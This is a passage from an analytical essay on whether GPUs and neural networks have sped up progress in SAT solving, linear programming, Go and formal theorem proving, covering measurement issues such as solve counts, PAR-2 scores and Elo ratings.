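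A graphics processor has thousands of simpler cores. It runs threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, and threads that need different instructions have to take turns. Fetching data from memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, so the processor needs plenty of other work to do while it waits. A single SAT search provides little other work, because each forced value may force the next one.

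Mixed-integer programming has a milder form of the same problem. Koch and colleagues found that no leading solver used graphics processors in 2020, because these processors suit dense tables of numbers and the solvers' tables are almost entirely zeros. New algorithms try to let a solver explore fewer branches, while new hardware mostly lets it explore more branches at once. Koch and colleagues say that algorithms and hardware used to reinforce each other more than they do now.

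### SAT on graphics processors

Two teams moved propagation to graphics processors and reported speed-ups of up to 15 and 6.7 times over simple programs of their own that scanned the clauses one by one. In their review of earlier work, Nadel and colleagues found no case where propagation on a graphics processor beat the watching method on an ordinary processor.

Their own program, GPAP-S, does well by taking on a different task, finding thousands of solutions to one formula rather than just one. Engineers need that many because they test chip designs with random inputs that meet certain constraints. GPAP-S can start around 100,000 searches in one batch, and it discards any search that reaches a dead end without learning from it.

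GPAP-S also replaces watching with arithmetic. Suppose a clause has three alternatives, numbered 2, 9 and 12. The program stores how many are left, 3, and the sum of their numbers, 23. When alternative 9 becomes false, the count drops to 2 and the sum to 14. When alternative 2 also becomes false, they drop to 1 and 12. Once the count is 1, the last alternative must be true, and the sum is its number. The threads can all do this subtraction together, without searching the clause. But the program has to update every clause containing the false alternative, while a solver that watches two alternatives in each clause can skip many of them.

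GPAP-S produced 83 to 1,571 times as many solutions per second as CMSGen, a program based on CDCL, depending on the group of circuits. Including preparation time, it produced 31 to 494 times as many. CMSGen ran on only one processor core, so it would do better with a whole processor. CMSGen was faster on five circuits where the team had asked for a rare output. At most 0.41% of GPAP-S's searches succeeded on these circuits, while CMSGen benefited from learning clauses. Graphics processors therefore help most when solutions are easy to find and the user wants many of them, whereas the SAT Competition mostly uses hard problems and asks for at most one solution to each.

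Other teams leave CDCL on ordinary processors and use graphics processors to suggest where it should search. *TurboSAT* (2025) reports speed-ups reaching 200 times or more on satisfiable competition problems. *GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to formulas with no solution.

GaloisSAT needs no training examples. It gives each variable in a formula an adjustable score for "true" and another for "false", and tunes them to satisfy as many clauses as possible. It then fixes the variables it is most confident about in 100 slightly different ways and gives the results to 100 copies of Kissat, which stop as soon as one finds a solution. For formulas without a solution, it takes the seven variables it is least confident about and gives each of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of their values to a separate copy of Kissat, and all 128 copies have to finish.

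| 2024 competition problems | Solved by Kissat on one thread | Solved by GaloisSAT with Kissat | Improvement in PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 with a solution | 157 | 179 (100 threads) | 8.41 times |
| 214 without a solution | 167 | 178 (128 threads) | 1.29 times |

At face value, this would be a large break from the past rate of progress. Kim and colleagues found that the 2025 competition winner was only about twice as good on PAR-2 as the 2006 winner. At that rate, an 8.41-fold improvement would take nearly 60 years, and a 1.29-fold improvement would take about seven.

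But GaloisSAT used at least a hundred times as many processor threads as Kissat, as well as two or more graphics processors. On problems with a solution, its copies of Kissat ran for about two minutes on average, or over three hours of total processor time. Plain Kissat averaged under 25 minutes, even with each failure counted as 10,000 seconds. Kim and colleagues also sorted the problems beforehand by whether they had a solution, whereas a user who didn't know this would have to run both methods side by side. A fair comparison would use a parallel solver such as Mallob.

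GaloisSAT's choice of variables seems to help. When the team split the unsatisfiable formulas on arbitrary variables instead, the results were worse than with no splitting. It is still unclear how much of the total gain comes from the graphics processors and how much from the extra threads.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

Linear programming has a better route to the new hardware. The traditional methods solve large systems of equations at every step, which is hard to do in parallel when most entries are zero. Newer solvers use a method that only multiplies. Suppose the task is to minimise the cost *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0. The solver gives each constraint a price, collects the prices in a list *y*, and repeats two updates:

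*x*′ = max(0, *x* − *τ*(*c* − *A*ᵀ*y*))

*y*′ = max(0, *y* + *σ*(*b* − *A*(2*x*′ − *x*)))

The first line moves the answer towards lower cost at the current prices. The second raises the price of constraints that the answer violates and lowers the price of those it meets with room to spare. The constants *τ* and *σ* set the step sizes. Each round needs only two multiplications by the table *A*, which a graphics processor can split among its cores. The solver may need many thousands of rounds, and reaching high precision can take a long time.

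These solvers now compete with the best commercial ones on some problems. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares several of them with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. The best of them, HPR-LP, solved 17 problems in one set, three more than Gurobi. New versions keep appearing, such as *cuPDLPx* (2025) and *H-PDLP* (2026).

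The hardware in such comparisons is often unequal. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) ran its own solvers on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the conventional solvers on a desktop processor. As of October 2025, the best linear programming solvers still ran mostly on ordinary processors, according to *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

The benefit for mixed-integer programming is less direct. Each branch gives the solver a slightly changed linear program, and the traditional simplex method can start from the previous answer, so a new method can save less time. But sometimes the first linear program, before any branching, takes most of the running time. Koch and colleagues saw this in several of their slowest problems, and a graphics processor could help a lot with those.

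### Whether new hardware has produced a break

By Koch and colleagues' figures, hardware and algorithms together made linear programming solvers 180 times faster in 20 years, or about 13 times faster per decade. To count as a break from this trend, solvers on graphics processors would have to be about 13 times faster than the best conventional solvers on typical problems, using hardware of similar cost. They may already be that much faster on some very large problems, but three extra solved problems in one test set are far from enough to show this in general.

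In SAT, graphics processors have produced large gains in sampling solutions, but no clear jump in progress on solving single hard formulas. The most likely exception among search-heavy fields is factoring large numbers, where programmers set two records in September 2026 after moving existing software to graphics processors.

The hardware lottery explains well why CDCL didn't speed up along with deep learning, but it is much less useful for explaining why neural networks haven't done more for SAT, because those networks could use graphics processors from the start. NeuroCore used 20 of them and still did no better than random numbers on competition problems. Chess is similar evidence, since AlphaZero's special chips put it only about a year ahead of the trend.

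## The view that counts of solved problems hide jumps

Neural networks that guide SAT solvers have typically added between a few problems and twenty to the solve count. Deep learning may still have made some programs much faster, because even a large gain in speed raises solve counts and Elo ratings only slightly.

Doubling a solver's speed brings only a few more problems under the time limit, because problems differ enormously in difficulty and running times vary widely. The 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solving, a relative of SAT in which constraints can contain numerical weights, shows this variation. In one category, the top solver finished 179 of 208 problems, with a median time of 0.51 seconds and an average of 59.70 seconds, according to CRIL, the French laboratory that runs the contest.

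### How much speed a solved problem is worth

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of problems a solver finishes within *t* seconds, and let *T* be the time limit. Suppose that around the limit, every tenfold increase in time adds *b* problems:

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*T*) + *b* log₁₀(*t*/*T*)

A program that is *s* times faster on every problem solves in *T* seconds the problems that the old one solves in *sT* seconds. It therefore solves *b* log₁₀(*s*) more problems in the same time.

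The SAT Museum's tables list each solver's total running time on the problems it solved, which is enough to estimate *b*. Under the formula above, about *b*/(*t* ln 10) problems finish during the second around time *t*, and each took *t* seconds. Every second of the time limit therefore adds *b*/ln 10 to the total. With a limit of *T* seconds, the total is *bT*/ln 10, so *b* is about 2.3 times the total divided by the limit.

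Biere and colleagues report that Kissat-MAB solved 3,953 of the anniversary collection's 5,355 problems in 1,886,768 seconds. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, *b* is about 869, or 65 for every 400 problems. If we use a round value of *b* = 60, a twofold speed-up adds about 18 problems and a tenfold one adds 60.

A lead of 13 problems then means that a solver is about 10^(13/60) ≈ 1.65 times as fast. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reported that lead over the 2025 competition winner for a solver that language models had rewritten.

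The value of *b* depends on the problems, as these estimates for Kissat-MAB show:

| Problem set | Solved | *b* per 400 problems | Speed-up equal to 13 more problems in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 competition | 80 of 100 | 53 | 1.8 times |
| Anniversary collection | 3,953 of 5,355 | 65 | 1.6 times |
| 2023 competition | 223 of 400 | 76 | 1.5 times |
| 2011 competition | 245 of 300 | 84 | 1.4 times |
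| 2022 competition | 284 of 400 | 122 | 1.3 times |

*b* also depends on the solver. On the anniversary collection, *b* per 400 problems is about 53 for the 2008 version of MiniSat but 11 for GRASP. This fits the experiment by Fichte and colleagues, in which moving from a 1999 computer to a 2019 one let Glucose solve 82 more problems and GRASP three more.

The even spread on a logarithmic scale is an approximation, but a reasonable one if difficulty comes from many factors that multiply together. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) tested whether the running times of local-search solvers follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The test rejected this for only 7 of 55 formulas, most of them small. These results describe the spread of times for a single formula, so they only indirectly support the spread across a competition's problems.

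We can also use these estimates to convert the museum's record into speeds. Glucose from 2012 solved 3,199 of the anniversary problems, and Kissat-MAB from 2021 solved 24% more. For Glucose, *b* is about 790 on the whole collection, so it would need roughly nine times as long to solve as many problems as Kissat-MAB, assuming its curve stays straight beyond the limit. A ninefold speed-up in nine years is about 28% a year, which is a much larger improvement than 24% in total.

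By the same conversion, Glucose is about 75 times as fast as Chaff from 2001, a gain of 48% a year. This probably understates the earlier progress, since Chaff solved fewer additional problems than Glucose with each tenfold increase in time. Counts of solved problems therefore hide large gains in speed, but those gains did not accelerate after 2012.

### Elo and doublings of computing power

Elo ratings compress progress in a similar way. A lead of *d* points corresponds to odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. Thompson and colleagues' figure for chess is 242 points for ten times as much computing power, which corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1. Each doubling of computing power adds about 73 points, so 242 plays the same role here as *b* does in SAT.

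At that rate, AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish would correspond to about 1.6 times as much computing power. Yet Stockfish needed between ten and thirty times as much thinking time to match AlphaZero. When programs have hours for each game, extra time adds few points, so a small lead can reflect a very large difference in speed.

### Years of progress on a squeezed scale

The main objection to this view is that rescaling a measure shrinks the yearly trend along with the jump. If solvers get *r* times faster each year, the solve count rises by *b* log₁₀(*r*) a year. A new solver that is *s* times faster adds *b* log₁₀(*s*). Dividing the jump by the yearly gain gives

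log₁₀(*s*) / log₁₀(*r*)

years of progress, and *b* has disappeared.

For example, if *b* = 60 and solvers get 28% faster each year, the solve count rises by about 6.4 problems a year. Suppose a new solver appears one year after the last one and is ten years ahead of the trend. It would deliver eleven years of gains at once, so it would be about 15 times faster than the last one and solve about 70 more problems. Nobody would overlook that in a competition with 400 problems. Sun and colleagues' guided CaDiCaL never gained more than three problems in a year's set, and squeezing can't account for the gap between three and 70.

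The objection assumes that people extrapolate the trend with the right curve. Raw speed that increases by 28% a year grows exponentially, so someone who drew a straight line through its last ten years would count a tenfold jump as about 98 years of progress, when the correct figure is about nine. For the same reason, AI Impacts' estimates of AlexNet's jump ranged from three to six years of progress, depending on the scale.

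It also assumes that the scale compresses the trend and the jump equally, which may not be true for AlphaZero. By Elo, AlphaZero was about one year ahead. But in Hippke's tests, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match a version released eight years later, or about 1.5 times as much for each year. At that rate, an advantage equivalent to ten to thirty times as much computing is worth five to eight years. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less and AlphaZero's lasted hours, so the two figures come from different parts of the scale. The true size of the jump is therefore uncertain, though it still seems to be less than ten years.

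### When running time grows more slowly with size

So far, the faster program has been faster by the same factor on every problem. A better algorithm might instead change how quickly running time grows as problems get bigger.

*Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) converts factoring problems into SAT formulas of adjustable size. The median running time of both Kissat and CaDiCaL roughly doubled with each bit added to the length of the factors, reaching about 10,000 seconds at 27 bits. At that rate, a solver twice as fast could handle factors only about one bit longer in the same time.

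Suppose a new solver's running time doubled only every two bits, but it was no faster on formulas that take one second, which by this trend have factors of about 14 bits. In 10,000 seconds it would reach about 40 bits instead of 27. A solver with the old growth rate would have to be about 10,000 times faster to do the same.

A similar change across a whole competition would be just as obvious. In this example, the new running time in seconds is the square root of the old one, so the solver could finish in 5,000 seconds a problem that used to take 25 million. With *b* = 60, the formula gives about 220 extra solved problems, more than the 73 that the 2025 winner left unsolved.

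### Competitions that change their problems

Counts of solved problems can still hide a jump if the test problems change. The SAT Competition replaces most of its problems every year. Of the 400 problems in the 2025 main track, Codel and colleagues list 184 as new submissions and 116 as older submissions that the organisers had not used before. The remaining 100 came from the anniversary collection.

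SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* requires each team in the main track to submit 20 new problems. At least ten must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. The MiniSat standard is fixed, but the hour limit allows harder problems as the team's solver improves. If solvers suddenly became ten times faster, teams could submit problems ten times harder the following year, and the number the winner solves might hardly change.

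Counts of solved problems may have hidden a small jump in 2023. On the museum's machines, the winners of 2021, 2022 and 2023 solved nearly the same number of their own year's problems (284, 281 and 285). But the 2023 winner was far ahead of the other two on the 2023 problems, though not on the 2022 ones.

The official results are even harder to compare. In 2026, SAT Competition used different problems, and possibly a different number of them, since it planned to use between 300 and 600. It also moved the main track from a computing cluster in Munich to one in Karlsruhe. The winner solved 327 problems in 2025 and 276 in 2026. If *b* = 60, the drop of 51 would mean that the best solver had become seven times slower, which is implausible because the 2025 winner's code is public and anyone could have entered it again.

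Changing the hardware can affect the number of problems solved as much as a year's progress does. Yu and colleagues ran the 2025 winner on their own computers and it solved 334 problems, compared with the official 327. The memory limit also fell from 128 gigabytes to 30 in 2025, and several runs crashed. In the museum's tests, the 2023 winner needed up to 40 gigabytes on the 2022 problems, so it might have done noticeably worse under the new limit.

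### Easy problems, hard problems and time limits

Competition organisers often remove problems that are too easy, as the theorem-proving championship CASC does. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* explains a new rule of this kind for the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition. Many problems in the previous competition took almost no time to solve, so the steering committee limited easy ones to 20% of the main tracks. A problem counts as easy if every solver in a small representative group finishes it within 60 seconds. By this definition, 35.5% of the available yes-or-no problems were easy.

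The group includes two of the lowest-ranked solvers as well as strong ones, so a breakthrough in one program wouldn't change the list much at first. Once other teams copied it, many more problems would become easy and the organisers would use fewer of those problems, making the long-term trend look flatter than it was.

Keeping an old set of problems has the opposite drawback. According to Biere and colleagues, the winners of 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022 each solve 80 of the 100 problems from 2002. On the 400 problems from 2020, which the developers of the later winners could have practised on, the same four programs solve 206, 248, 271 and 277. Someone who tested only on the 2002 problems would have concluded that solvers had stopped improving.

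Time limits hide gains too. A problem solved in one second adds as much to the count as one solved in 4,999 seconds. SAtRes reports that at the 2026 competition, the parallel solver Mallob solved 300 problems on 32 processor cores and 301 on 800 cores. The limit was 1,000 seconds per problem with 32 cores and 200 seconds with 800, so if both tracks used the same problems, the extra cores let Mallob do the same work in a fifth of the time, a gain the counts don't show.

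PAR-2 only partly corrects for this. The 2025 winner's score was 2,265 seconds, of which 1,825 came from the penalty for its 73 unsolved problems. If *b* = 60, doubling a solver's speed would lower its score by about 450 seconds rather than halve it.

A single total can also hide a large gain on one type of problem. In 2025, the winner solved only six more problems than the runner-up. Its PAR-2 score on satisfiable formulas was about half the runner-up's (716 seconds against 1,397), but it solved four fewer unsatisfiable ones. If a neural network made solvers ten times faster on circuit checks alone, the total for a mixed set of problems could easily hide the gain.

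### Noise

Random variation can hide a small jump or produce one. A solver that makes random choices takes a different time on each run, even on the same formula. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) therefore measured each formula 100 times. Doing that for 400 problems with a 5,000-second limit on each run could take more than six years of processor time per solver.

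Suppose two equally good solvers disagree on 40 problems, and luck decides which of them solves each one. A lead of about six (the square root of 40) would be unremarkable, and a lead of 13 or more would come up about one time in 25. Running many solvers on the same computer also slows them down. CRIL accepted slowdowns of up to 10%, enough to lose a solver two or three problems when *b* is 60. This much noise makes it hard to tell a good year from an average one, but it could not hide 70 extra problems.

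### Measures that create jumps

Researchers who study large language models have debated the reverse problem, in which scores make smooth progress look sudden. Some had reported "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire all at once. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) attributes much of this apparent suddenness to how people scored the answers.

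If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

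Jason Wei, who led a 2022 paper on emergence, replied in a blog post that the exact answer is often what matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that some jumps remain under smoother scores. On several tests, models did no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. So the choice of score seems to explain some of these jumps but not all.

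Both debates involve a fixed conversion from one scale to another. Such a conversion doesn't mislead people who know its shape and can see the earlier trend, but the trend is hard to see at the ends of the scale. A model that almost never gets a whole answer right scores close to zero even while its accuracy on individual digits steadily improves. We can similarly infer little about how good GRASP was from its 7 out of 400 on the 2022 problems. Solve counts are much more informative in the middle of the range, where SAT solvers have been since about 2005.

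### Running times on one fixed set

The best evidence would be every solver's running time on each problem in one fixed set, measured on the same machines. The museum already has much of this data for solvers up to 2023. Biere and colleagues also tested a newer version of Kissat for their 2024 talk, and it solved 301 of the 2022 problems, 25 more than the 2020 version. Using the older version's *b* of about 115 on that set, those 25 extra problems correspond to a speed-up of about 1.65 times, or 13% a year. Even this may overstate the progress, because the developers could have tuned the newer version on those problems by then.

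No similar test has compared the 2025 and 2026 winners, or solvers with and without neural guidance, on problems that none of the developers have seen. Such a test should give the old solvers much more than 5,000 seconds, because if a new solver takes ten seconds and an old one runs out of time at 5,000, the result shows only that the new one is at least 500 times faster. It should also run each solver several times and report results separately for each family of problems.

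Some of the problems should also come in series of increasing size. CRIL wanted to sample from such series in 2026 but could not identify them in time. The factoring formulas already form one. On a logarithmic plot of running time against size, a constant-factor speedup lowers a solver's line without changing its slope, while a better growth rate makes the line flatter. Kissat and CaDiCaL have almost the same slope, so a flatter line would be easy to recognise.

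## Whether cheap checking protects search or helps learning

A program can check a proposed solution to a SAT formula in a fraction of a second. Some people conclude that fast checking keeps conventional search competitive, because it makes search fast and leaves a neural network little to add. Others conclude that it helps learning, because a network improves by making attempts and finding out which ones worked, and an exact checker can supply unlimited feedback without anyone labelling examples. If the second group is right, learning should advance fastest in search-heavy fields.

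### The verifier's law

In 2025, Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the case for learning a name. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. More specifically, he thinks training works well to the extent that a task meets five conditions:

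- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, rather than only pass or fail them.

Wei reasons that a network learns most when it can take many training steps that each contain a lot of information. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the feature that best predicts what AI can learn. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that the learner must be able to start again and make many attempts.

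SAT meets these conditions about as well as any task. A proposed assignment either satisfies the formula or does not, and a computer can check millions of assignments in parallel. SAT does not meet the condition about ranking, but neither do most popular AI tests, and Wei's remedy of averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems works equally well for SAT. The main exception to fast checking is a proof that a formula has no solution, which can take a long time to check.

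So the law seems to imply that networks should have overtaken SAT solvers early on, at least on the industrial formulas that conventional solvers already handle. Some other formulas may need exponential time whatever the method, and Wei could reply that those aren't "possible to solve".

One of Wei's own examples, Sudoku, suggests a better answer. He lists it among the puzzles that are slow to solve and trivial to check. That is true for people, but a Sudoku puzzle is also a small SAT problem, and an ordinary solver finishes it in milliseconds. Someone could easily train a network to solve Sudoku, but it would be of no use because existing solvers already do this so well. The verifier's law is about how easily a network learns a task. Whether progress in the field then speeds up sharply depends on how far the network outperforms existing programs, which also benefit from easy checking.

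### Go before neural networks

Go is a good test because it has exact rules and an unambiguous result, and programmers had worked on it for decades. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess.

No program can search chess or Go to the end, so it has to stop partway and judge unfinished positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Schaeffer (2001) describes how game programmers accepted simple formulas of this kind for decades because they were fast. In Go, a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to compensate. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), the best formulas known judged Go positions at a beginner's level.

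Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, write that the main obstacle for Go programs that searched as chess programs did was the lack of a fast and reasonable way to judge positions. From about 2000 to 2006, Go programs could make little use of faster computers, while chess programs used the extra processing power to look further ahead, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

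Go programs did improve, but from a low level. Each year the program that won the Ing Cup played strong young players, who gave it a handicap of free stones at the start. A program first won with 17 free stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997. When the contest ended in 2000, no program had won with nine.

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, lets a Go program assess a half-finished board without a hand-written formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games from that position to the end and counts how many each side wins. It then plays more of its remaining games from the moves that have done well so far. This is possible because the rules of Go give an exact result for each finished game.

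Within about six years, Go programs went from kyu (learner) ranks to amateur dan (expert) ranks. Extra processing power also became useful again. Grace found that Zen, a leading program, gained close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013, about the same as the long-run trend of one stone a year.

These quick games are a crude measure, though, because they show who tends to win from a position when both sides play badly. Better moves would make the result more informative, but choosing them takes time, and each game can last hundreds of moves.

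### How AlphaGo combined networks with search

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept tree search and added two kinds of neural network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). A policy network suggests moves, and a value network estimates who will win.

The team first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It picked the same move as the human 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of it then played against older versions of itself, receiving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move.

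The team trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. Positions from the same game are nearly identical and share a result, so a network trained on whole games had memorised who won.

During a game, AlphaGo explores a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

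*Q* + *k* × *P*/(1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average result of that move so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gives it, *N* is how many times the search has tried it, and *k* sets how much weight the network's suggestion gets. (The full program uses a slightly more complicated version.) Suppose two moves have the same *Q*, and the network gives them probabilities of 40% and 5%. The likelier move starts with a bonus of 0.40*k*, which falls to 0.05*k* after seven tries. Only then does the unlikely move get its turn. Most of the 250 legal moves therefore get almost no attention unless the search finds something wrong with the favourites.

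When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, then updates *Q* for every move on the path to that position. After the search ends, it plays the move it tried most often.

The policy network took three milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the two microseconds needed by the simple rule that AlphaGo used in its quick games. AlphaGo could still use the network, despite a gap that seems far too large under the break-even rule, because it ran the network only once for each position it added to the tree, on graphics processors that worked alongside the rest of the search. The value network replaced a slower method, which was to average the results of many games played out by the strong policy network. Its estimates were nearly as accurate and took 15,000 times less computation.

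Silver and colleagues also measured what each part contributed:

| Parts used with the tree search | Elo |
|---|---|
| Quick games only | 1,457 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Value network and quick games | 2,077 |
| Policy and value networks | 2,177 |
| Policy network and quick games | 2,416 |
| All three | 2,890 |

Adding the value network to AlphaGo's other two components raised its rating by 474 Elo points, or about two amateur ranks at roughly 230 points per rank. Adding the policy network raised it by 813. Replacing Stockfish's handcrafted position evaluation with a network gained about 90 points. Draws compress Elo differences in chess, so the comparison is rough, but the networks seem to have added much more strength in Go.

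### AlphaGo's results, and a version without human games

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs, when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal games. Science News' *Year in review* (2016) reports that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016.

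AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged the two networks into one that outputs a list of move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of the result. They also dropped the quick games.

Training started from random play. At each move, the program ran a tree search guided by the current network, which produced a better set of move probabilities, **π**, than the network's own. At the end of the game, the rules gave the winner, *z*, as +1 or −1. The team then adjusted the network to minimise

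(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ

plus a small penalty that discourages overfitting. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result. The second, summed over all moves *a*, pulls the network's suggestions towards the moves that the search preferred. A better network then makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second, larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. According to Google DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Master also defeated the world number one, Ke Jie.

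The team trained another network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Human games had been a convenient way to start, but the exact results of finished games were enough.

Learning did not make the search unnecessary, however. The large network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its top-ranked move without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it used search.

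### How far Go moved from its trend

The ratings make it possible to compare AlphaGo with the earlier trend of about one rank a year:

| Program | Elo | Ranks above Crazy Stone, at 230 points each |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2015 | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, October 2015 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo on many machines, October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.3 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 7.9 |
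| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 12.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 14.2 |

The first jump in Go programs' strength was worth four or five years of progress. The handicap games support this because four stones were worth about three ranks under the rules DeepMind used, and a 77% win rate adds roughly one more. By late 2017, programs had gained about 14 ranks in two years, which put them 12 years ahead of the old trend.

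The later figures are less certain than the early ones. The rate of 230 points per rank comes from amateurs, and a rank is probably worth more points among players who make few mistakes. If a rank were worth twice as many points throughout, Go would have been about five years ahead rather than 12. The top ratings also depend mostly on games between versions of AlphaGo. Hardware was a factor in 2015, when the larger version of AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, while Crazy Stone used 32 ordinary ones. But AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips.

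Other Go programmers had also begun to use neural networks in late 2014, and the networks were very effective, according to computer-go.info. This makes DeepMind's lead over its rivals look smaller, but it doesn't weaken the case that neural networks broke the trend.

Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the level of the best humans. They covered the last part, from strong amateur to world champion, in about two years.

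### Final and intermediate feedback

Chess, like Go, has exact rules and a definite result, but AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, was only about a year ahead of the trend in chess. Since results are quick to check in both games, quick checking can't explain the difference between them.

The difference probably comes from what a program can learn before the game ends. Final feedback is the result at the end, such as a win or a valid proof. Intermediate feedback is any earlier sign of whether the attempt is going well. Chess and Go both have exact final feedback, but chess programs also had fairly good intermediate feedback from counting pieces, which was quick to compute. Go programs had no intermediate feedback until 2006, and then only rough estimates from playing quick games.

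This could reconcile the two sides, because they have different kinds of feedback in mind. Wei argues that exact feedback on the final answer gives a network an unlimited supply of reward. Good feedback on intermediate steps makes conventional search strong. Learning should therefore help most where the final answer can be checked exactly but intermediate feedback is poor.

First-order theorem proving, where networks have helped more than in SAT, fits this pattern. Every clause a prover derives is valid, so it has no feedback on which clauses are useless until it finds a contradiction, whereas every conflict gives a SAT solver some information about its mistakes.

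But a SAT solver's intermediate feedback is incomplete, because a conflict rules out part of the search without showing how much is left. When a formula has no solution, it is hard to tell whether a solver that has run for an hour is nearly finished or has barely started. A network that could estimate how much search remains might be very useful, but so far nobody has trained one that makes a large difference. Perhaps the task is too hard, or too little carries over from one formula to the next.

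### Proof checkers and AlphaProof

Formal mathematics is another test case. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The user states a goal and enters commands, called tactics, that change the goal or split it into smaller ones.

Three tactics can prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first writes the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*, which leaves the goal of finding a number whose double is 2*k* + 2*m*. The second supplies *k* + *m*, and the third does the arithmetic, leaving no goals. A small trusted program inside Lean then confirms the whole proof.

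Lean immediately rejects a step that breaks the rules, but it accepts any number of valid steps that bring the proof no closer to completion. There are also unlimited possible steps, because a tactic can include any expression, as the second one did with *k* + *m*. So formal proof resembles Go in that the final result is exact but there is little guidance along the way.

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to use that verdict as a reward, much as AlphaZero used the results of games. The company announced it in July 2024, and Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it fully in *Nature* in 2025. They took a language model trained on code and mathematical text and trained it further on proofs people had written in Lean. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one by searching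 possible tactics, and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, because it was still a precise statement to practise on.

AlphaProof also trained while it was working on the hardest problems. It generated many variations of each problem, some of them easier, and learned from the ones it could prove. This deals with the lack of intermediate feedback on the original problem, because AlphaProof gets feedback each time it proves a variation.

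At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. No AI system had reached medal standard before, though people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had nine hours in total. This jump is hard to convert into years of progress because formal proof has no long record of scores like the one for SAT.

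### Proofs by AI in 2026

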